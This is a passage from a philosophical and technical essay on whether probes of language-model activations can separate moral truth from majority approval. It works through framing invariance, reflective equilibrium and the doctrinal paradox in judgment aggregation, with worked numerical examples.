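Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90 percent of the time and to "Do you oppose?" 40 percent of the time. Then p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.6, so the stance is 0.5 and the bias is 0.3. The framing penalty for the pair is b² = 0.09.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of it (−0.70) was a preference for the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the printed options. With extended reasoning, the bias shrank by 0.70. Huang also had the models rate the options on numerical scales under 24 combinations of wording and format. A model's stance varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms of the rating question. The ratings also correlated strongly with the decisions the models stated in their own words (median correlation 0.87).

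These experiments record a model's answers, not the activations that a probe reads. A feature in the activations could be more or less stable across wordings than the answers are, and truth probes can also be sensitive to the prompt.

### Which kinds of approval pass

Framing invariance rules out a feature that tracks how a rater would react to the exact wording. Suppose 30 percent of people call it wrong for the captain to turn round when they read that she will save five, and 60 percent do when they read that she will leave one to drown. A feature that tracks the majority's immediate reaction changes from "not wrong" to "wrong", which gives a framing penalty of 1. This is useful because such reactions help to predict what people write next.

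A feature for the average verdict passes. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define such an average for language models:

average = Σ P(z) × (probability of choosing the act under wording z)

The sum runs over the wordings that the researcher treats as equivalent, and P(z) is the weight of wording z. The same formula works for people's verdicts. Each case gets a single average, so the result cannot depend on which of these wordings a particular text uses.

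The average depends on the weights. With equal weights, 45 percent of people call the captain's act wrong, so the majority verdict is "not wrong". If three-quarters of descriptions mention the person who drowns, the figure is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 52.5 percent, and the verdict becomes "wrong". Scherrer and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the researcher and note that different choices can lead to different conclusions. A feature that represents either average would pass the test, though at least one of the two averages gives the wrong verdict on the captain.

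A settled verdict, one that people keep after considering all the wordings, passes for the same reason. Training on approval may even make a model's verdicts more stable under some changes of wording, although chatbot training also seems to introduce a bias towards "no". On ambiguous dilemmas, most models in the 2023 survey split their answers, but four large proprietary models made clear choices that were consistent across question forms and similar to one another's. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) suggests that these preferences may come from extensive training on human preferences.

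Stable verdicts can also conflict. In Huang's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the dilemmas differently from most other models, and its ranking remained stable when the dilemmas were reworded. Two conflicting rankings can both be stable in this way, although at most one can be correct.

### Who decides what is mere wording

In a variant of the lifeboat case, the captain can reach the five only by steering over the one swimmer and killing him. Five people live and one dies, as before. A researcher who treated descriptions as equivalent whenever the outcomes match would put both cases in D. A probe that gave 0.1 to "It is wrong for her to leave him" and 0.9 to "It is wrong for her to run him over" would then have a framing penalty of 0.64.

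That probe might be right. On many moral views, doing harm is worse than allowing it, so killing the swimmer and leaving him to drown deserve different verdicts. Experts are divided on this. In 2012 results included in Demaree-Cotton's survey, 56 percent of philosophers with a doctorate in ethics agreed that saving people by killing one person is worse than saving them by allowing one to die. In the other groups, between 44 and 59 percent agreed, depending on the order of the questions.

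Two wordings for each of the two versions of the case make four descriptions. If the researcher keeps the versions separate, framing invariance allows four sets of verdicts, because the captain's act in each version can be judged wrong or not wrong. Treating the versions as one case leaves only two sets, "both wrong" and "neither wrong". This excludes, without argument, the view that the captain may leave the swimmer but may not run him over. If that view is correct, the constraint has ruled out the correct set of verdicts.

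Wrongly treating two versions as different is safer than wrongly treating them as equivalent. If they do not differ morally, a constraint that does not require the same verdict on both fails to eliminate some rivals but does not rule out the right answer. A researcher who is unsure whether two descriptions are equivalent should therefore leave one of them out of D, even though this makes the test weaker.

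The same choice affects how researchers interpret their experiments. Cheung and colleagues call the models' preference for inaction a bias. That is natural when a model gives opposite advice on the same decision. But in a dilemma about medically assisted suicide, someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die could regard the same preference as a moral view.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer changed details such as whether the hostages in a story were strangers or "your family". Across 22 models, most such changes made breaking a moral rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a survey of 132 people, making the victims close to the reader had an effect of 12.2 points. Sauter and Schirmer treat these details as morally relevant, but a strict utilitarian who values every life equally might put both versions in D and count the shift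 as a failure. Sauter and Schirmer also added vivid descriptions of suffering, which shifted people's judgments by 10.5 points. A description of terrified screams could be only decoration, or it could convey how much people are suffering.

Even changing "Jim" to "you" is controversial. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's survey, participants judged whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among philosophers, 36 percent said yes when the person was "you" and 9 percent when it was "Jim". Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 19 percent saying yes for "you" and 53 percent for "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the person's identity is irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton replies that readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and that this information may matter morally.

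Huang's questions assume that a person must either approve or oppose, but someone with no view could honestly answer "no" to both. Then p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so the bias is −1, the largest possible in magnitude, even though the person has not contradicted themselves.

One way to settle such questions is to ask people. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all preserved the core conflict. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) also calls for an independent check that paraphrases have the same morally relevant content. Such checks are useful for catching careless rewrites, but reviewers have to use their own sense of what is morally relevant. This can build approval into the constraint, as can the list of relevant properties for universalizability.

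It is better to include two descriptions only if each follows logically from the other, given background facts that both texts state. "Exactly 200 of the 600 will live" and "exactly 400 of the 600 will die" meet this standard on any moral theory. The original disease problem meets it only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. A reader who takes it to mean at least 200 has a good reason to prefer that programme. "Going back on her word" and "choosing a concert over a day of lifting boxes" are equivalent descriptions of Ana's act for people who know the whole story, but a probe has access only to the text, so both texts have to mention the promise, the concert and the boxes.

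Even under this strict standard, the constraint rules out some features. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Those labels don't matter under any serious moral theory, so a researcher can safely eliminate any feature that changes with them. The standard also treats the two lifeboat cases as different cases, which leaves open whether running the swimmer over is worse than leaving him to drown.

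## Agreement between judgments of acts and judgments of principles

Universalizability and framing invariance both compare one verdict on an act with another. People also judge general principles, such as "It is wrong to break a promise merely to enjoy yourself", which imply verdicts on particular acts. If a model accepts a principle and accepts that an act falls under it, it should also accept the verdict that follows. This constraint can reveal a conflict between a judgment of a principle and a judgment of an act, but it doesn't determine which judgment should change.

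### A penalty for rejecting what follows

Let P be the principle about promises, F the claim that Ana would be breaking a promise merely to enjoy herself, and V the verdict that this would be wrong. P and F together entail V, so V can be false only if P or F is false. The probability that V is false therefore cannot exceed the probability that P is false plus the probability that F is false:

1 − p(V) ≤ [1 − p(P)] + [1 − p(F)]

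Rearranging gives p(V) ≥ p(P) + p(F) − 1, and a researcher can penalise a probe for any shortfall:

principle penalty = max{0, p(P) + p(F) − 1 − p(V)}²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to P, 0.9 to F and 0.3 to V. The score for V should be at least 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Raising V to 0.8 would remove the penalty, but so would lowering either P or F to 0.4.

A probe can also avoid the penalty by giving every principle a score near 0, and those scores may be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses "anti-theorists", who think ethics should be local and practical and may end up accepting no general principles.

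Many everyday principles are also weaker than they sound. "Keep your promises" normally means "Keep your promises unless something more important comes up". It has no consequence for Ana until someone judges whether the concert is more important than helping her brother. F then includes a moral judgment, and a probe can avoid the principle's consequence for Ana by labeling F false.

### Which judgment gives way

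The conflict is sharper when a principle has no exceptions. One such principle is "Save the greater number", understood to mean that saving as many lives as possible is always obligatory. It clashes with common verdicts on two well-known cases:

- In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him.
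- In the transplant case, a surgeon can save five dying patients only by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs.

The principle makes both acts obligatory, but people commonly judge both wrong. If a person can accept or reject the principle and can judge each act obligatory or wrong, there are eight combinations. The constraint rules out the three in which the person accepts the principle but judges at least one act wrong, and it allows the other five.

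Suppose that someone starts with the principle and both common verdicts, and that dropping the principle carries a penalty of w and each verdict reversed carries a penalty of c. Reversing only one verdict leaves the other in conflict with the principle, so the two repairs with the lowest penalties are dropping the principle (w) and reversing both verdicts (2c). If w = 5, dropping the principle has the lower penalty when c = 3 (5 against 6), but reversing the verdicts does when c = 2 (4 against 5). Either repair restores full agreement, so the constraint cannot show whether the principle or the verdicts were right.

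The result also depends on how many cases the researcher includes. Let w = 5 and c = 2, and add a case in which a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot only by having an innocent man executed. Reversing all three verdicts now carries a penalty of 6, so dropping the principle carries the smaller penalty, 5. Yet the third case may add little evidence if people object to all three killings for the same reason.

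A less drastic repair is to add an exception: "Save the greater number unless this requires killing someone." This fits the common verdicts and keeps much of the original principle, so its penalty may be smaller than w. The researcher has to choose the size of that penalty too.

Philosophers sometimes revise their judgment of a case instead of the principle. In *Turning the Trolley with Reflective Equilibrium*, Rechnitzer (2022) reconstructs Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that a bystander must not divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, although many people think he may.

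### Reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify a logical inference by showing that it follows accepted rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, either can change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he used the name "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches after revising judgments of cases and of principles until they agree.

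Rawls started only from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also let them discard judgments they have little confidence in. Considered judgments can be about general principles as well as particular cases.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgments, making only minor changes to those judgments. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, says the result describes a person's moral sensibility the way a grammar describes a speaker's command of a language.

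Wide reflective equilibrium demands much more, since the person must consider every principle that their judgments might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may end up rejecting many of their initial judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form, required background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose someone defends "Never kill one person to save others" by appealing to a theory of what persons are, but accepts the theory only because it condemns pushing the man off the bridge. The theory then adds no support for the principle beyond what the footbridge verdict already gives.

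Narrow equilibrium, applied to a whole population's verdicts, is very close to a coherent model of what that population approves of. Wide equilibrium has a better chance of correcting mistakes that everyone shares, and some of its defenders think it can provide evidence of objective moral truth. Rawls, more cautiously, called the method "a kind of psychology" and did not assume that such truths exist. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts this partly psychological account with Daniels's, which deliberately avoids psychology.

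### Where the weights come from

According to another encyclopedia's entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, people decide what to revise by what seems most likely to be correct after due consideration, or by how strongly they believe each judgment. Their confidence is therefore the obvious source for w and c, and a researcher can measure it by asking them.

One way to turn confidence into a penalty is to use the logarithm of the odds, so that reversing a claim to which a person gives probability q carries a penalty of ln[q/(1 − q)]. If the judgments are independent, reversing the claim multiplies the probability of the whole combination by (1 − q)/q, and logarithms turn these products into sums. The consistent repair with the smallest total penalty therefore gives the most probable consistent combination.

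Suppose people are 95 percent confident in "Save the greater number", so that w = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

| Confidence in each verdict | Cost of reversing both (2c) | Cheaper repair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.77 | Reverse both verdicts |
| 82% | 3.03 | Drop the principle |
| 90% | 4.39 | Drop the principle |

A difference of two percentage points determines which repair gives up less. The framing experiments described earlier shifted the share of people who accepted a verdict by far more. If a researcher used such shares to measure confidence, the wording of the footbridge case could determine whether the principle is kept.

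The assumption of independence matters just as much. Both verdicts may come from a single aversion to killing, in which case they could be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, reversing both adds c only once. At 90 percent confidence, c is 2.20, less than the 2.94 for rejecting the principle, so the verdicts are reversed and the principle is kept.

Other sources of weights have problems too. Equal weights (w = c) would mean rejecting any principle that conflicts with two or more verdicts, however doubtful the verdicts. A language model's probabilities come from training on human text, so they probably reflect human confidence. Ideally, a researcher would give more weight to the kinds of judgment that are usually correct, but identifying them requires moral questions with known answers, which labelled training also lacks.

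### Starting from bad judgments

In 1979 Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral judgment matches its credibility. Without such a reason, reflective equilibrium might turn prejudices into a coherent fiction. In the example, w and c measure how strongly people believe the judgments, but they should measure how likely the judgments are to be correct.

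T. M. Scanlon and other defenders reply that the process of reflection, rather than people's initial confidence, justifies the result. Someone who has compared rival principles and removed contradictions usually has a more credible view than someone who has not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues. This is a good reason to reflect, but a more credible view can still be wrong.

Peter Singer's 2005 objection concerns the footbridge verdict in particular. Brain imaging had found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing the man than when they considered diverting a trolley. Singer attributes this difference to evolution, since people could kill by pushing a million years ago but by diverting a trolley only in the past century or two. He argues that how long a way of killing has been possible has no moral importance.

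If Singer is right, the footbridge verdict should perhaps have a weight of 0. With w = 5 and c = 3, reversing both verdicts would then mean giving up a total weight of 3 instead of 6, and "Save the greater number" would survive. A psychological explanation of one judgment could therefore change the outcome. But the explanation is not enough by itself, because the claim that the manner of killing doesn't matter is another moral judgment that needs a weight.

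Defenders of wide equilibrium answer that a person can treat Singer's argument as one of the background theories and revise their judgments accordingly. Singer considers a method that can absorb any criticism "close to vacuous". Scanlon concedes much of this but replies that the method still excludes some views. For example, nobody may decide in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another doesn't count. This is a reasonable defence of wide equilibrium as a way of doing philosophy, but it gives no formula for how much Singer's argument should change c, so it doesn't help a researcher who needs a penalty for training a probe.

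Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) use a more extreme example: "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." A person could hold this view calmly, confidently and without any personal stake, so it could count as a considered judgment. They argue that it could also survive into equilibrium if the person adjusted their other judgments and principles to fit it. By contrast, someone who started with baseless assumptions about fruit flies and applied the best scientific methods would have to correct them. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the process should start only from judgments that have some independent justification. Whether its results were justified would then depend mainly on whatever justified those starting judgments.

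Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reply that a position in wide equilibrium must be at least as plausible as the relevant alternatives, and its principles must cover many cases systematically, so making everything else fit a judgment is not enough. Human rights and versions of the Golden Rule both count against killing at random, and it is hard to think of a credible premise in its favour. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit they cannot prove that someone's judgment in favour of such killing would never survive. They accept that if it did, it would be reasonable for that person to hold it, though others could reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

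Their reply is convincing about a lone eccentric, though they acknowledge that it relies on empirical assumptions about people's actual moral commitments. It is much weaker against a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. In the village with the well, the caste ban might fit hundreds of other judgments about marriage, food and worship, and the villagers might have a general theory of purity that supports them all. An outsider's arguments could still change their minds, but comparing the villagers' principles with their verdicts would not show that anything was wrong.

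### When different starting points lead to different ends

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned narrow equilibrium into a mathematical model. A person has a set of commitments (the claims they accept) and a theory (a consistent set of principles). The model scores the two together:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

Account is highest when the theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many claims, and faithfulness is high when the person keeps the commitments they started with. The α weights on these three measures add up to 1, and the paper's main examples use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The person alternates between choosing the best theory for their commitments and choosing the best commitments for their theory, until neither step changes anything. Beisbart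 and colleagues prove that this process always stops.

The footbridge and transplant cases can be put into this model with four claims: "Save the greater number", the rival principle "Never kill one person to save others", and the two verdicts that the killings are wrong. The rival principle implies both verdicts, and "Save the greater number" implies that both are false. If a person adopts one of the principles and accepts exactly what it implies, account and systematicity are both 1. The score is then 0.9 + 0.1 × faithfulness, where

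faithfulness = 1 − (k/4)²

and k is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

Suppose three people all start by accepting "Save the greater number" and judging that pushing the man is wrong. None has a view on the rival principle, and they differ only about the transplant.

| Starting view of the transplant | Score for "Save the greater number" | Score for "Never kill one person to save others" |
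|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.975 (k = 2) | 0.994 (k = 1) |
| No view | 0.994 (k = 1) | 0.994 (k = 1) |
| Not wrong | 0.994 (k = 1) | 0.975 (k = 2) |

The first person does best by adopting the rival principle and the third by keeping the original one, so they reach opposite verdicts on both cases. The two principles tie for the second person. Each of the three could make their own principles and verdicts agree fully.

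Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on four sets of starting commitments, with two rival principles that could each explain some of them. Three sets led to the same best state, including one that began with a contradiction. The fourth set fitted both principles equally well and had two equally good end states, so random choices during the process determined which one the model reached. People can therefore converge if one principle fits all their starting points best, but they may diverge if their initial judgments favour rival principles.

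The starting commitments affect the score only through faithfulness. If faithfulness had a weight of 0, any single principle would score 1 as long as the person accepted exactly what it implied. "Kill at random occasionally" would then score as high as any other principle, even though the process would still begin from the person's commitments. With a positive weight, the score favours positions close to the starting judgments, so Brandt's question about their credibility applies again.

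Brandt also complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, which earlier writers had not specified. Their model counts every commitment equally, but they note that it would be easy to build a version with individual weights, like w and c. When they tried 500 random sets of starting commitments, the process reached the highest possible score 95 percent of the time. It is therefore good at finding high-scoring states, but a high score is not evidence that the verdicts are correct.

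*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model to study whole communities. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but communities had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. This kind of result does not trouble Scanlon, because he thinks two people can be equally justified in holding different views. He may be right about justification, but a probe has to give one answer about the footbridge, and "wrong" and "not wrong" cannot both be correct.

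### Language models' principles and verdicts

Research on whether language models apply their own principles goes back at least to *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), by Nunes and colleagues. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, reports that they found a systematic gap between models' stated principles and their judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this "moral hypocrisy" among the signs that models' moral representations can be brittle.

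A gap of this kind need not be a contradiction. The study used tests based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care and fairness. On the theory's standard questionnaire, respondents rate how much each concern matters in general. In its short scenarios, they rate how wrong particular acts are. A model might rate loyalty as fairly unimportant and still judge a betrayal harshly. Those answers are in tension, but the constraint applies only when the principle and the facts entail the verdict, and "Loyalty is fairly unimportant" does not entail a verdict on any betrayal.

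Researchers have mostly tested things other than whether models' judgments of acts agree with their judgments of principles. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published from 2020 to 2025. All but one evaluated models' verdicts on cases. Of the 69 papers, 75 percent compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers, and 41 percent measured consistency across similar cases or repeated questions. The 48 percent that asked models to justify their verdicts came closer to testing agreement with principles, because a justification often cites one. A researcher would still have to check whether the model applies that principle to other cases.

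A direct test would be to ask a model about P, F and V in separate conversations and count how often it accepts P and F but rejects V. Suppose the model accepts both P and F in 60 of 100 such sets, and rejects V in 15 of those 60. The failure rate is 15/60, or 25 percent. Dividing by 100 would reward a model for rejecting principles, and one that rejected all of them would get 0, the best possible score. Some failures would also be due to chance, because models sometimes change their verdict when they judge the same text again, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

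A model that accurately represents majority approval could have a high failure rate, because majorities can accept a principle and reject its consequence. A low failure rate would not show which judgments a model had given up to become consistent. A model that drops "Save the greater number" and a model that recommends pushing the man off the bridge could both have a failure rate of 0.

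## How majority approval can contradict itself

A person who accepts a principle and the relevant facts but rejects the conclusion that follows from them has made a logical mistake. A majority can accept the same premises and reject the same conclusion even when every individual is consistent, because different people may make up the majority on each claim. A feature that represents what most people would say can therefore be inconsistent, and a consistency constraint can rule it out.

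### Three consistent raters

Suppose Ana told her brother "I should be able to help on Saturday" and then went to the concert. Three raters judge three claims:

- F: Ana's act breaks a promise.
- P: Breaking such a promise is wrong.
- V: Ana's act is wrong.

Each rater sees nothing else wrong with the act, so they accept V if they accept both F and P, and reject it otherwise. Nora accepts both. Omar thinks Ana made a promise, but that a favourite band is a good enough excuse for breaking it. Pia thinks breaking such a promise would be wrong, but that "I should be able to" is not a promise.

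| | F | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Pia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Nora, Omar and Pia are each consistent, but the majority accepts F and P and rejects what follows from them. A probe that reported the majority verdicts would output 1, 1 and 0, giving a principle penalty of (1 + 1 − 1 − 0)² = 1, the highest possible. Majority verdicts obey the negation rule, so checking that rule would not reveal the problem.

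Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges vote on the elements of a case and on the verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of the three claims, so all three vote against the plan even though a majority accepts each reason for it.

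The contradiction appears only when someone turns the votes into yes-or-no verdicts. The shares of raters who accept F, P and V are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which satisfy the rule because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. If the raters are consistent, shares always satisfy it, for the same reason that probabilities do. The constraint therefore rules out a feature that tracks the majority verdict but not one that tracks the share of people who approve, but the latter incurs a confidence penalty of (1/3)² ≈ 0.11 on each of these claims.

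### Why another voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual judgments into group judgments, and they ask it to meet four conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that consistent people might hold.
- It counts everyone equally, so the result stays the same if two people exchange all their views.
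- It treats all claims alike. The group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- The group's verdicts are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

No rule meets all four conditions if the claims include two independent ones, the claim that both are true, and the denial that both are true. Ana's case has this structure because the raters treat V as equivalent to "F and P".

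In the table of votes, F, P and "not V" have two supporters each. A rule that counts people equally and treats claims alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because F and P imply V. If it rejects them, it must accept V to be complete, but V implies F, which it has rejected.

The example extends to any larger odd number of raters by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both F and P and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to F, one to P and one to "not V", so all three keep equal majorities. With an even number, half the raters can accept V and half reject it. The rule must then accept either both V and its denial or neither.

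The argument doesn't depend on the threshold for acceptance, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support. Its most disputable condition is that the rule treat all claims alike, which List and Pettit admit is demanding, but relaxing this condition slightly does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that allows a different rule for each claim, as long as the verdict on a claim depends only on people's judgments of that claim. If the group must also accept whatever everyone accepts, the only rules left are those that always copy one person. If that person is Nora, a feature for her verdicts would be consistent no matter how bad her judgment was.

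### Three repairs and their verdicts on Ana

In practice, groups reach consistent decisions by giving up one of the conditions. They may vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. In Ana's case, F and P both pass, so the group concludes that her act is wrong. If they instead vote only on the conclusion, V fails by two votes to one, and the group concludes that her act is not wrong.

A third method is to choose the consistent set of verdicts that overrides the fewest of the raters' nine answers.

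| Candidate verdicts (F, P, V) | Nora's answers overridden | Omar's | Pia's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie on the number of overridden answers. Ana's act is wrong according to one and not wrong according to the other two. Counting changed majority verdicts instead does not break the tie, because each candidate changes exactly one.

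A different measure of distance breaks the tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins object that counting answers can count one disagreement twice. For example, Nora and Omar disagree about V only because they disagree about P. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of verdicts into the other, which makes the distance between Nora and Omar 1 instead of 2. The four totals become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and "wrong" wins.

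A group can also require more than majority support before accepting a claim. For three claims, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees that the accepted claims do not contradict one another. Here that threshold would leave F, P and V all undecided, so it is no use for a probe that has to give confident verdicts.

One reason to prefer one repair over another is that it is more likely to be right. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, supposes that F and P each have a correct answer and that raters find it more often than not. Suppose F and P are both true, and each rater has a 60 percent chance of being right about each, independently. Then only 36 percent of raters can be expected to accept both. In a large enough group, the majority will almost certainly accept F and P but reject V, so voting on the premises gives the right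 verdict on V and voting on the conclusion gives the wrong one. If at least one premise is false, however, voting on the conclusion is at least as likely to give the right verdict on V.

This is a good argument about juries, but applying it to morality assumes that most people are more likely than not to be right about P, which is in doubt. In the village with the well, nearly everyone accepts the caste ban, so asking more villagers would only make the majority more likely to give the wrong answer.

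Ruling out the raw majority is still useful. If a probe confidently accepts F and P and rejects V, a researcher can tell without any moral labels that at least one of its verdicts is incorrect. But all the repairs use only the raters' answers as input, so they remove the contradiction but still produce a form of approval.

### Accepted principles that cannot all be true

Approval can also be inconsistent because principles that seem obvious one at a time conflict with one another. Nobody can then accept them all and be consistent. Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, has several examples. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, discusses a simple one with three principles:

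- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse.
- A population in which everyone is equally well off is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- The Repugnant Conclusion is false. This is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that, however well off the members of an equal population are, some population whose members all have lives barely worth living would be better.

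If we add 99,000 people with a welfare of 1 each to a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each, the larger population is no worse, by the principle about adding people. Its average welfare is 199,000/100,000 = 1.99, so by the principle about equality, a population of 100,000 people who all have a welfare of 2 is better than it. So if we can rank any two populations, 100,000 lives barely worth living are better than 1,000 excellent ones. The same steps work however high the original welfare is, if we add enough people.

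Many philosophers respond by rejecting the principle about adding people. Arrhenius shows that this does not solve the problem. He proves that no complete ranking of populations by welfare alone can meet the following six conditions, none of which is the rejected principle:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
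3. For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one whose life is slightly worse than neutral is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
4. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
5. It is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.
6. An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

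In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a similar theorem from five conditions that he considers weaker and more compelling. The theorem does not assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, and it allows some populations to be incomparable.

A feature would be inconsistent if it marked all six conditions as correct because most people accept each one. Several theories avoid this inconsistency by giving up a condition. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare, gives up condition 4. Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts only how far each life is above or below a positive threshold, gives up condition 5. A rule that ranks populations by their worst-off member gives up condition 3. A probe could match any of these theories and be consistent.

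Arrhenius relies on what philosophers find compelling, so most people may not accept all six conditions, and ordinary judgments may conflict sooner. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants thought it bad to create new unhappy people. In other experiments, though, participants preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average welfare. Prompting reflection strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. Because the two results come from separate experiments, they show a conflict in the overall pattern of approval, but not necessarily in any one person's views.

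### How often a dataset would need such conflicts

A contradiction in majority approval affects training only if the dataset contains enough such cases. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on many sets of three claims like F, P and V. For each set, the loss is the average CCS loss on the three claims plus the principle penalty. On Ana's case, a probe that follows the majority with full confidence has a loss of 1.

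The probe can avoid most of that loss by becoming less confident. Suppose it gives 0.7 to F, 0.7 to P and 0.3 to V, and gives their denials 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The confidence penalty is then 0.3² = 0.09 and the principle penalty is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1 − 0.3)² = 0.01. The loss falls to 0.10, yet each output is still on the majority's side of 0.5. Giving the principle penalty more weight barely helps, because with outputs of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 that penalty is 0 and the loss is only 0.11.

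If a fraction r of the sets contain such a conflict, following the majority therefore adds about 0.1 × r to the average loss. Levinstein and Herrmann's linear probes had losses of 0.002 to 0.004, and conflicts would have to occur in 2 to 4 percent of the sets to add that much. Conflicts in one set in 1,000 would add 0.0001, which other imperfections in the probe would easily mask. A probe that could not lower its confidence only on these sets would have a loss of 1 on each, so conflicts in 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the sets would be enough to add 0.002 to 0.004. These figures are rough, since the residual loss on moral claims could be quite different.

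The majority contradicts itself when more than half the raters accept F, more than half accept P, and fewer than half accept both. If each of three raters is equally likely to accept both claims, only F, only P or neither, this happens in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4 percent. List calculates a rate of 21.6 percent for 11 raters, approaching 25 percent as the group grows. Conflicts could be much more common or much rarer than these figures if the four responses are not equally likely.

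Small changes in people's views can greatly change these figures. Suppose each rater has a 20 percent chance of accepting only F and a 20 percent chance of accepting only P. With 1,501 raters, the probability of a conflict is 78 percent if each has a 49 percent chance of accepting both, and 22 percent if that chance is 51 percent. As the group grows, the first probability approaches 100 percent and the second approaches 0. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extend this kind of result to groups whose members' underlying views can be related in any way. They note that a lack of datasets has limited research on how often the paradox occurs in practice.

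Conflicts are probably rare in existing moral datasets. When a text plainly states that Ana made a promise, nearly everyone accepts F, so nearly everyone who accepts P also accepts V. If 95 percent accept F, a conflict is possible only when between 50 and 55 percent accept P. If more than 75 percent accept each premise, more than half must accept both, so a conflict is impossible. Filtering F and P for 95 percent agreement, the threshold used for Reddit posts in ETHICS, would therefore remove every conflict of this kind.

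Majority approval can be consistent even when raters disagree. List and Pettit describe groups whose members can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Raters who differ only in how strict they are might form such a line. With an odd number of raters, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every claim, so it is as consistent as that person. A researcher using the consistency constraint against majority approval would therefore have to look for cases like Ana's, where people disagree both about whether she made a promise and about whether breaking it would be wrong.

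## The argument that a coherent model of approval passes the same tests

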